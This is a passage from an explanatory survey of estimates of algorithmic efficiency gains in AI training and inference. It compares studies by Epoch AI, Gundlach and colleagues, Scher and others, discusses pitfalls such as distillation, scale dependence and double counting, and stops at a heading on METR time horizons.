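In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) used published results instead of retraining models. They fitted an equation that predicts a model's ImageNet accuracy from its compute, training data and year of publication. Using data on 124 models, they found that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halves every 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

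Erdil and Besiroglu explain the gap between 9 and 16 months partly by AlexNet's low accuracy. Early models can reach an easy target with a little extra compute but might need an astronomical amount to reach a hard one, so a hard target makes progress look faster. In their table of targets, the halving time falls from 7.7 months at 60% accuracy to 0.7 months at 88%. However, at AlexNet's accuracy, about 63% on this measure, the table still implies less than 8 months, so the choice of target doesn't explain a result of 16. They also suggest that retrained models benefit from modern software libraries. That should matter little, because Hernandez and Brown counted operations, and a faster library does the same operations in less time. The gap may be noise, since 16 months is well within the interval around the 9-month estimate.

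*Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study led by Anson Ho and Tamay Besiroglu, applies the same approach to text. A language model's loss, L, measures how badly it predicts the next token. Scaling laws relate the loss to the number of parameters, N, and the amount of training data, D:

L = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β,

where A, B, α and β are constants. The study treats better methods as if they were extra parameters and extra data. After Y years, N counts as N × e^(gY) and D as D × e^(hY). Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, the compute needed for a given loss falls at the combined rate g + h, and it halves every ln(2) ÷ (g + h) years.

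The researchers tried about 90 versions of this equation on 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Their preferred version gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. That is a 2.7-fold gain a year, which later work usually rounds to 3. When they pooled the ten best versions, the median was 7.8 months and the interval ran from 1.5 to 17.6.

From 2014 to 2023, the estimate implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold, but no comparison in the data shows even a 10,000-fold gain. The study also covers only pre-training, and it can't separate better data from better use of the same data. With updated data, Epoch AI now gives the interval as 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study for a range of 2-fold to 6-fold, which matches the original, narrower interval.

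Predicting text is a narrow test of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale, then applied the straight-line formula above. It estimated the slope k within families of models that share methods and data. Only Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 had enough results, with four models each. The average slope was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the yearly efficiency gain was e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6-fold.

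This result is very sensitive to the slope. Estimating the slope from Llama 2 alone gives 4-fold a year, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20-fold. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it. When they estimated the slope from all the models together, they got 2.7-fold. A simple regression on compute and release date gave 20-fold. The same benchmark results therefore support estimates from about 3-fold to 20-fold a year, depending on the method.

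*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) fits a regression to a larger set of models, 809 released between October 2022 and March 2025. The regression has separate terms for compute, release period and developer. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, methods shared across the industry became 7.5 times as efficient between the first period and the last. The midpoints of those periods are about 19 months apart, so the rate is roughly 3.5-fold a year. On a mathematics benchmark, the shared gain was 11-fold, or more than 4-fold a year.

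### Companies don't choose their compute at random

A regression on published models can count differences between companies as progress over time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that *Algorithmic progress in language models* treats every company's methods as equally good in any given year. But some companies have better methods, and companies can choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments.

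If the companies with the best methods also use the most data, the estimated rate of progress will be too low. Of these two factors, the regression includes only data, so it attributes too much of their models' success to data and too little to progress over time. But a company with better methods might use less data, because it can beat its competitors without more. In that case, the estimate will be too high.

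Whitfill ran simulations with the study's actual dataset sizes and dates. In them, the true rate of improvement in data efficiency was 45% a year, so the data needed halved every 18 months.

| Correlation between quality of methods and amount of data | Estimated progress per year | Implied halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.5% | 50 months |
| None | 45% (correct) | 18 months |
| −0.5 | 93% | 9 months |

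The size of the error depends on how much companies differ, which Whitfill had to assume, so the exact numbers mean little.

One piece of evidence suggests that the study's estimate of progress is too fast. The exponent β is about 0.37 in experiments that keep methods fixed, but about 0.04 in the study's own fit. The study calculates the rate of progress by dividing the effect of a year by β, so using 0.37 would make the calculated progress about nine times slower. If the same correction applied to the whole rate, the halving time would increase from 8.4 months to more than six years. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The study attributes its low exponent to the scale of the models in its data.

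Mertens and colleagues confirm that companies differ greatly in how efficiently they use compute. DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers do, and Microsoft gets 60 times as much. Even after the regression accounts for developer and release period, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

Their data don't show the direction of the bias. All the major developers are more efficient than the small ones and can also afford more compute, which would make estimates of progress too low. But developers that focus on smaller models also appear more efficient, which would make the estimates too high, although this pattern is not statistically significant. Because the regression has a term for each developer, lasting differences between companies don't distort its estimate of 3.5-fold a year. The estimate could still be wrong if companies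 systematically give more compute to either their better or their worse models.

Ho replied in a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, calling the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of the 2024 study. Ho still thought that efficiency was improving several-fold a year, because different approaches pointed that way and so did individual comparisons. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, an older version of the exam above. Ho calculates that this implies a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. The comparison makes a halving time of six years hard to believe, since the five years between the two models would then be worth less than a factor of two. (Some of the improvement could come from larger models, if OpenAI used their outputs to train the small one.)

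Ho's best guess is that algorithmic efficiency across all of training, including post-training, improves 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. This is a personal judgment, and Ho says it might be different on another day. But a range this wide is reasonable, because the choice of method alone can change an estimate sevenfold.

### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Some of the fastest estimated rates of algorithmic progress are for catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an old result falls. Frontier progress is how much more compute the newest models would have needed with older methods. Researchers can observe catch-up progress directly, but to measure frontier progress they have to estimate the outcome of a huge training run with outdated methods, which nobody has carried out.

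Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, measured catch-up among models from 2023 to 2025. The capability scores are from Artificial Analysis, a company that averages the results of ten benchmarks, and most of the compute estimates are from Epoch AI. For each score level, Scher found the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to their compute and release dates.

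| Score level | Models on the line | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 70-fold |
| 20 | 8 | 9-fold |
| 25 | 7 | 210-fold |
| 30 | 5 | 17-fold |
| 40 | 6 | 17-fold |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 2 | 2-fold |

The median across all the levels is 16-fold a year. An average on a logarithmic scale, with weights Scher chose by judgment, is 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title. These rates correspond to halving times of about three and two months, respectively.

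With so few models on each line, one unusual model can change the slope drastically. The line for a score of 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with roughly a tenth of the compute, and nobody thinks methods improved tenfold in that week. Ho and colleagues had tried the same approach on their own data and found rates between 2-fold and 400-fold, with a median of 10-fold, but they put the results in an appendix because they considered them unreliable. In a more extreme example they give, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with a fifth of the compute, which works out to 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, a year.

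Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of that paper, objected that Scher's result came mostly from Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher reran the analysis without those two models. The median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell only to 44-fold. Shah withdrew the claim but still considered the estimates too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks. Reasoning models also do more computation when they answer, which the training figures don't count. But Shah agreed that 3-fold a year was too low for catch-up.

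Scher and Shah also made similar predictions. In September 2025, the most efficient model scoring at least 65 had taken about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher expected a 20-fold drop over a year in the compute needed to reach that score, and Shah expected a drop of about 13-fold.

In a separate check, Mertens and colleagues found that the smallest amount of compute that reached 15% on MMLU-Pro, after adjusting for guessing, fell 50-fold among major developers and almost 8,000-fold when they included small ones. Their data cover two and a half years, so the amount fell at least 5-fold a year by the first measure and 36-fold by the second. The gap suggests that the rate depends heavily on whose models one counts.

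One reason catch-up is so fast is distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT and took 3% as much compute to train. But DistilBERT couldn't be trained without BERT, and training both took 3% more compute than training BERT alone. The apparent 33-fold gain in efficiency leaves out the compute used to train BERT.

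Whether to include distilled models depends on the question. Scher includes them, reasoning that anyone reproducing an old result can normally learn from existing models. Ho and colleagues exclude them from their main estimate, which concerns the compute used in a model's own training run. Including them lowers the estimate only from 6-fold to 5-fold, but developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation, so the main estimate probably still includes some distilled models. Distillation is less useful to a company at the frontier, which has no better model to copy.

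More compute explains most of the recent progress at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues compared Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best models in their first and last periods. Compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's. Their estimate that training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold is probably too high. Llama 2 70B took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have needed about 4 × 10^27, eight times as much as Grok 4, the largest known training run. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, the growth was at most 600-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 600-fold growth is still about three times as large as the 7.5-fold improvement in shared methods.

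| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Halving time | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition | 1.7× | 16 months | 13 years |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 2.5× | 9 months | 7.5 years |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Predicting text | 2.7× | 8.4 months | 7.0 years |
| Mertens and colleagues | Exam questions, shared methods only | 3.5× | 6.6 months | 5.5 years |
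| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmarks | 6× | 4.6 months | 3.9 years |
| Ho's best guess | All of training | 10× | 3.6 months | 3.0 years |
| Scher, median | Catching up | 16× | 3.0 months | 2.5 years |
| Scher, weighted average | Catching up | 57× | 2.1 months | 1.7 years |

The rates at the bottom of the table are more useful for predicting how soon other developers will match an existing model than for predicting when AI will first reach a new level. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites the whole range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. It examines how long a legal limit on training compute would keep dangerous models out of reach, which depends on how quickly other developers catch up. If a dangerous capability takes a thousand times more compute than a small group can obtain, the group could reach it in 6.3 years if efficiency improves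 3-fold a year, or in 1.7 years at 60-fold, even if its compute never grew.

### The price of running a model

A model that takes less compute to train can cost more to use. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. Scher notes that the newer model still costs more to run, because its price per token is similar and it uses many more tokens to reach an answer.

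Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Better methods account for only part of this decline, because hardware also gets cheaper and competition reduces profit margins. To remove the effect of competition, they looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so sellers have little room to charge more than the cost of the hardware. They divided the price decline for these models by a hardware improvement of about 1.3-fold a year and attributed the remaining 3-fold yearly decline to better methods.

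For GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the figure is 3.22-fold, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). That paper combines four estimates of efficiency and gives this one half the weight. It treats the training and running figures as agreeing, since both are about 3-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) similarly compares halving times of 8 months for pre-training, 7.5 months from the price data, and 6 months from a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

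However, similar numbers don't necessarily indicate agreement here. Gundlach and colleagues use a rule of thumb that the computation needed to run a model is proportional to its number of parameters, and that this number is proportional to the square root of its training compute. If better methods reduced parameters and data equally, a tenfold fall in training compute would make the model only √10, or 3.2, times cheaper to run. On that rule, the price data fit Ho's figure of 10-fold a year for training better than they fit 3-fold. But the rule can't reliably convert one rate into the other, because developers often break it by training a small model on extra data to make it cheap to run.

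Other estimates of how fast prices fall are much higher. Scher found that the price per token at a fixed capability fell about 82-fold a year, and earlier work that Gundlach and colleagues cite found falls of 10-fold to 1,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for their lower result. They measure the price of completing the whole benchmark, which includes the extra tokens that reasoning models write. Their data start in April 2024, after the earliest and possibly fastest price cuts. They also include almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

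The rate also depends on the level of performance. The price of reaching GPQA scores in the highest range fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell 1.7-fold. Distillation and designs that use only some of a model's parameters for each token may explain part of the difference.

The newest capabilities are getting more expensive even as old ones get cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on the same benchmarks rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length. At a constant price, scores on GPQA improved only about half as fast. A forecaster estimating when AI will be cheap enough to replace some kind of work therefore needs to know whether a model can already do it. If one can, the falling price at fixed quality is the right trend to use, but that trend is little help in predicting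 the price of a capability that doesn't exist yet.

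## Effective compute and whether the two rates can be multiplied

If training compute grows 5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold, effective compute, the product of the two, grows 15-fold a year and doubles every 3.1 months. A thousandfold increase then takes 2.6 years, compared with 4.3 years if only training compute grows.

Hernandez and Brown made an early calculation of this kind in 2020. They multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain in efficiency over the same years, and got a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. This is how much more compute it would have taken to reach the abilities of 2018 by scaling up the methods of 2012, with extra data and some tuning "but nothing more clever than that". They had measured the 25-fold gain on models that only had to match AlexNet, but applied it to the largest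 training runs of 2018. They described this part of their paper as more speculative than the rest. *Algorithmic progress in language models* later multiplied a millionfold increase in compute since 2014 by its 22,000-fold gain in efficiency to get 22 billion.

Multiplying the growth rates of compute and efficiency works as a forecast only if a better method saves the same factor of compute at every scale. Efficiency also has to keep improving at the same rate even if compute growth speeds up or slows down. Finally, no improvement can be counted in both rates, which is hard to ensure when engineers redesign chips and training methods together.

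Distillation causes a further problem. Epoch AI points out that it reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities but doesn't let a developer reach greater ones with the same compute, which a true rise in effective compute would do.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* warned that the gains it estimated might depend on scale. In small models, some old methods work better than new ones, and some new methods may do little. The researchers also tried equations in which better methods change the slope of the line. These explained 88% to 91% of the variation in data held back from the fit, compared with about 91% for the preferred equation, so the data could barely distinguish a constant multiplier from a changing slope.

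### How a gain can grow with scale

A model's loss has a floor, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The part above the floor falls as a power of training compute, C:

loss − floor = A ÷ C^α.

The exponent α sets how steeply the loss falls. Suppose an old method has constants A₀ and α₀ and a new one has A₁ and α₁. To match a new-method model trained with C, the old method needs C multiplied by

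gain = (A₀ ÷ A₁)^(1/α₀) × C^(α₁/α₀ − 1).

If the exponents are equal, the last term is 1 and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows as developers use more compute, even if nobody improves the method again.

### Removing the improvements one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They trained a small, 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, the network design behind current language models. Then they replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

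| Modern component | Older alternative | Gain from the modern one |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's calculation | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a rule for updating parameters | Stochastic gradient descent, a simpler rule | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17× |
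| Cosine schedule for the learning rate | Older schedules | less than 1.05× |

They also built a "retro" Transformer that used the older alternative for everything in the table except AdamW. The modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one, compared with the 3.55 times expected from multiplying the separate gains.

The same thing happened in a comparison with the LSTM, an older network design that reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold advantage for the modern Transformer, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold. Nearly all of this shortfall comes from the four changes in the retro Transformer. The researchers compare it to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might work worse there than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the swap exaggerates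 how much engines have improved.

The size of the shortfall depends on how one measures it. The 1.33 comes from lines fitted to models of many sizes. Individual training runs give 2.7, which is much closer to the predicted 3.55, though they also give an advantage over the LSTM of 5.9 instead of 7.9. The combined gain is smaller than the product either way. This is a problem for estimating an efficiency rate by multiplying the reported gains of individual inventions, but it doesn't by itself rule out multiplying total efficiency by compute.

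Other improvements were hard to test in such small models, so the researchers took estimates from earlier papers. They assumed gains of 2-fold from mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token), 3-fold from better datasets and 1.6-fold from better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the 7.9-fold gain gives a total of 76-fold, about 1/290 of 22,000.

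### Scaling LSTMs and Transformers

To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes, up to about 20 million parameters for LSTMs and 29 million for Transformers. They trained all the models on the same web text and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs.

The exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for the retro Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The two Transformers improve with scale at nearly the same rate, so the steeper slope came from the Transformer itself rather than from later refinements. On the fitted lines, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. The advantage is about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP and about 90-fold at 10^18.

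The other change whose benefit grows with scale is in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into more parameters. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that developers should increase data about as fast as parameters. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction by assuming that Chinchilla's formula for the loss was right, and didn't train models to measure it. They found that the correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget. The same formula gives a factor of more than 40 at 10^25 FLOP.

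In the latest version of the paper, the total gain between 2012 and 2023 breaks down as follows.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's recommendation | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's recommendation to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else the researchers included | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The two changes that depend on scale therefore account for 88% of the gain. A 3,360-fold gain over 11 years averages 2.1-fold a year, or a doubling every 11 months. The gain is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and the researchers think the gap could reflect better data, inventions they left out or errors in the exponents.

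These figures have changed since the first version, which ran to 2025 and a larger training budget, 2 × 10^23 FLOP. That version's total gain was 21,400-fold, as cited in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 analysis by the research group Forethought. The two changes made up 91% of the gains in that version, according to *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary from the researchers' laboratory, MIT FutureTech. The latest total is lower, at 3,360-fold, partly because it stops two years earlier, in 2023. But the abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, also stops in 2023, and it gives 6,930-fold, about twice the latest figure. The share from the two changes has stayed near 90%, so it is better supported than any of the totals.

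### What happens if compute stops growing

Forethought used the first version's figures to compare efficiency along the historical path, where training runs kept growing, with efficiency at a constant 10^18 FLOP.

| 2017–2025, first version | Along the historical path | Compute held at 10^18 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain in efficiency | 21,400× | 155× |
| Doubling time | about 7 months | about 13 months |
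| Growth per year | 3.3× | 1.9× |
| Wait for a thousandfold gain | 5.8 years | 10.8 years |

If training compute stopped growing, a forecaster who multiplies the usual rates would expect growth in effective compute to slow from 15-fold a year to 3-fold. On Forethought's figures, it would slow to 1.9-fold. This difference matters most for forecasts in which spending levels off, since they rely on efficiency gains continuing after compute stops growing.

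Even 1.9-fold may be too fast, because almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to Transformers, which developers can make only once. In the latest version, all the changes except the two scale-dependent ones combine for a 2.6-fold gain. That is one doubling every 4.4 years over the six years from the Transformer's introduction to 2023. But this estimate covers only the inventions the researchers included, and leaves out most of the work on data and post-training.

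The 13-month figure also applies only to a constant budget of 10^18 FLOP, and a larger one would give a faster rate. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that methods may have improved only 20-fold over about a decade, less than the 32-fold gain that hardware would have made by doubling every two years. Small developers have therefore gained much less from new methods than the largest companies have.

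At 1.9-fold growth a year, a legal limit on training compute would also keep a capability that needs a thousand times the permitted compute out of reach for longer, 10.8 years instead of the 6.3 calculated earlier for 3-fold growth. Forethought concludes that such limits would be more effective than their supporters had assumed, and that banning research into better methods would be less necessary. That conclusion doesn't cover catching up through distillation.

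Forethought also suggests that the past could understate future progress, because larger training runs make some inventions easier to discover. An advantage too small to notice in a small experiment can become obvious in a large one. Today's companies can run experiments that nobody could afford in 2017, so the methods they can find may be better or worse than those in the earlier record.

### The choice of reference method

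The rate of progress also depends on which old method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger Transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts design, so nothing new is invented from one model to the next. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage increases with scale. But they are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so by that comparison the growth rate is zero.

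Growth relative to LSTMs is a valid measure, but a forecaster can easily count it twice. Suppose training compute rises 5-fold in a year and methods don't change. On the modern Transformer's line, the part of the loss above the floor falls by 14%. Relative to LSTMs, efficiency has risen 1.9-fold and effective compute 9.3-fold. On the flatter LSTM line, a 9.3-fold increase also lowers that part of the loss by 14%, so the two calculations agree. But a forecaster who applies the 9.3-fold increase to the Transformer's line will predict a fall of 19%, because that steeper line already includes the advantage of using Transformers at larger scale.

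The same mistake is possible with any measure of capability. If a forecaster uses current models to estimate how capability rises with compute, the efficiency gain should also be measured relative to current models. A gain measured relative to the methods of 2012 should be combined with the rate at which capability rose with compute under those methods.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes argues that the 8-month halving time is mostly a product of this effect. Suppose developers switch to Transformers in 2018 and then only make them bigger. If the advantage over LSTMs grows tenfold by 2025, the estimate would include a further tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though the algorithms hadn't changed. A commenter doubted that the study's estimate has this flaw. The data include models of different sizes from the same years, so if later models did no better than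 earlier ones with equal compute, the regression should find no progress. That is right in principle, but as the commenter acknowledged, the largest models also tend to be the latest, so the regression can't separate the effects of size and date well.

### How far the experiments reach

The largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so estimating the gain at 10^22 means extrapolating by about five orders of magnitude. Over that range, small errors in the slope produce large errors in the estimate. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in each direction, while keeping the losses at 10^16 FLOP as measured. The total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

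The LSTM's slope could also be wrong because of poor tuning. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, while almost nobody has studied how to scale LSTMs. With better settings at each size, LSTMs might improve faster with scale, which would shrink the gap. Similarly, researchers long thought stochastic gradient descent was much worse than AdamW for training Transformers, until a later study found settings that nearly closed the gap.

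The assumption of a constant 2-fold gain from mixture-of-experts designs probably understates the importance of scale. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute, but their estimates, 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and 20-fold at 10^20, differ too much to settle the size of the effect. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, used about a tenth as many chip-hours as Llama 3.1 405B, and Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* finds that the model's most important innovations work best at scale. Gains can also shrink with scale. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering training data helps small training runs but that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all.

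The experiments didn't measure improvements in data or in any stage after pre-training, and they cover methods only through 2023. The paper cites an estimate that reasoning models, which came later, brought gains equivalent to about 10 times more compute. Forethought suspects that the training behind these gains also depends on scale, because a model learns from its successes and a small model rarely succeeds. Nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute.

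Anson Ho, who co-led the 8-month study, partly accepts the criticism. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho writes that the experiments lend "quite a bit of weight" to scale as an explanation for the fast estimates. If efficiency rose 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier. Ho finds it hard to believe that differences in their algorithms alone could account for that. But Ho is wary of relying on one small study, and thinks better data explains much of the gain. In the year before the newsletter, models improved considerably while training compute grew little. Better data could explain that improvement, whereas a scale-dependent method delivers larger gains only when compute grows.

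This disagreement affects what we should expect if compute growth slows. If most of the efficiency gain came from two methods that benefit from scale, further gains would slow along with compute. If most of it came from better data, efficiency could keep improving, unless the data also work best in larger models. Ho still guesses that the overall rate is 10-fold a year, well above what these experiments can account for.

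### Counting one gain as both hardware and software

Even a gain that is the same at every scale can be counted in both factors. Dario Amodei wrote in 2025 that new ideas act as "compute multipliers". In his example, a multiplier of two lets a company reach the same score on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. He described frequent multipliers of about 1.2, occasional ones of about 2 and rare ones of about 10, and guessed that the total was now "maybe ~4x/year".

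Byrnes finds this hard to believe. At 4-fold a year, seven years of progress would make language models 16,000 times as efficient to train. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have contributed less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year. Commenters pointed out that Amodei was guessing the current rate, and that the rate could have been lower before. Byrnes accepted that but still read the passage as implying a gain of at least 3,000-fold over the seven years, and suspected that some of the multipliers were also being counted as growth in compute.

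Byrnes gives the example of a company that achieves 60% of its chips' peak speed. It buys more chips, communication between them becomes a bottleneck, and utilization drops to 40%. Its engineers then find a way to bring it back to 60%. This makes training 1.5 times as fast, and they might call that a compute multiplier of 1.5. But suppose the company had doubled its number of chips. With utilization back at 60%, it performs twice as many operations as it did originally, and an outside estimate of training compute will show that doubling. Multiplying by another 1.5 would wrongly give a threefold increase.

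Figures for large training runs fit this account. A commenter listed utilization of 30% for Megatron-LM in 2019, 46% for PaLM in 2022 and 39% for Llama 4 in 2025. Much of engineers' work over those years went into keeping utilization from falling as clusters grew.

In another of the essay's examples, a company buys chips that handle shorter numbers faster, and its researchers adapt the training method so that the lower precision does little harm. Training becomes 1.3 times cheaper. The researchers' work made this gain possible, but the chips' higher rated speed per dollar already includes it. A commenter added that new hardware features usually need new software before anyone can benefit from them, which makes hardware's contribution hard to separate from software's.

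Where to count the gain from moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers depends on the unit of compute. If a forecaster counts every operation equally, the move raises training compute, and the gain belongs there. If the forecaster weights operations by the bit length of the numbers, as Epoch AI does for price-performance, training compute doesn't rise, and the gain can be counted under algorithmic efficiency.

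Amodei's wording supports Byrnes's suspicion but doesn't prove it. Amodei writes that new generations of hardware have the same effect as better ideas, and that an earlier estimate of 1.68-fold a year, which equals Hernandez and Brown's 16-month doubling, left out "efficiency and hardware". He gives his 4-fold guess immediately afterwards. If that guess includes cheaper hardware, it measures growth in effective compute per dollar, and a forecaster should multiply it by growth in spending. With spending growing 3.5-fold a year, effective compute would grow 14-fold a year. Multiplying by the 5-fold growth in training compute instead would give 20-fold and count cheaper hardware twice.

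Some commenters objected that Byrnes had defined algorithmic progress too narrowly. One listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, including an optimizer called Muon that may give a 2-fold gain by itself. One of those researchers replied that the techniques came after the period their paper covers. After such comments, Byrnes raised his estimate for learning algorithms from 3–5-fold to 10-fold.

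The commenter who listed the techniques also pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, used about a tenth as much compute as two model families from 2023 to reach the same score on a test of common sense. No published technique explained the difference, so the commenter saw it as evidence of hidden algorithmic gains. Byrnes thought data was a more likely cause, since Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, and it provides little evidence about progress over time because the older model was more efficient.

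Another commenter argued that post-training belongs in any measure of efficiency, because a small model with post-training can match a much larger one without it. Others assumed that compute multipliers include better data. Both definitions are reasonable for forecasting what models can do, but using them requires a rate measured on benchmarks. The 8-month estimate is based on how well models predict a fixed set of texts, where better data and post-training help much less.

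### What made GPT-2 cheaper to match

The cost of matching GPT-2 shows how much the choice of measure can matter. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's chips for a week, which cost about $43,000. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open-source project, now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks after three hours of training on eight H100s, which costs $73. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, halving every 9 months. That is close to the 8-month estimate, but the fall in dollar cost also reflects cheaper hardware.

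Byrnes suggests a breakdown of the 600-fold fall. The halving times below follow from his factors.

| Source of the saving | Factor | Halving time if this were the only source |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 32 months |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 36 months |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5× | 64 months |
| Better training data | 8× | 28 months |
| All four | 600× | 9 months |

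The hardware factor comes from Epoch AI's estimate that price-performance improved 30% a year. The other three are guesses that Byrnes chose to make the product equal 600, so they show only that such a breakdown is possible. Data gets the largest factor because GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat was trained on carefully selected educational text. An earlier version of the essay assigned a larger factor to better use of the hardware. A commenter doubted that better use could account for a factor of 10, partly because Google's chips already ran close to their peak speed on the main calculations in 2019.

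Excluding cheaper hardware, the cost fell 100-fold, halving every 13 months. Excluding better data as well, it fell 12.5-fold, halving every 23 months. A forecaster who multiplied the full 9-month rate by growth in training compute would count cheaper hardware twice. Using the 13-month rate avoids double counting only if the estimate of training compute doesn't already include the gains from better hardware utilization.

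## Measured capability

A forecaster can avoid most of these accounting problems by extrapolating what models can do instead of what goes into them. If the best models complete longer tasks every year, that trend already includes the effects of more chips, better data and better methods, so the forecaster doesn't have to separate them or risk counting one twice. They also don't need to know how capability responds to effective compute.

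Extrapolating measured capability assumes that the causes of past gains will keep growing as before. Today's capability trends formed while developers were raising training compute several-fold a year, so they are weak evidence about a period of flat budgets. Extrapolation also assumes that success on the measured tasks carries over to the work the forecaster cares about.

Most benchmarks are poorly suited to extrapolation. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* points out that nobody can forecast future models' scores on tests hard enough to challenge them, because nobody has written those tests yet. Scores also stop at 100%. Task length has no upper limit, and it puts easy and hard tests on one scale. The AI Futures Project, which builds timeline models on this measure, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's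 *Against the METR graph*.

### How METR computes a time horizon

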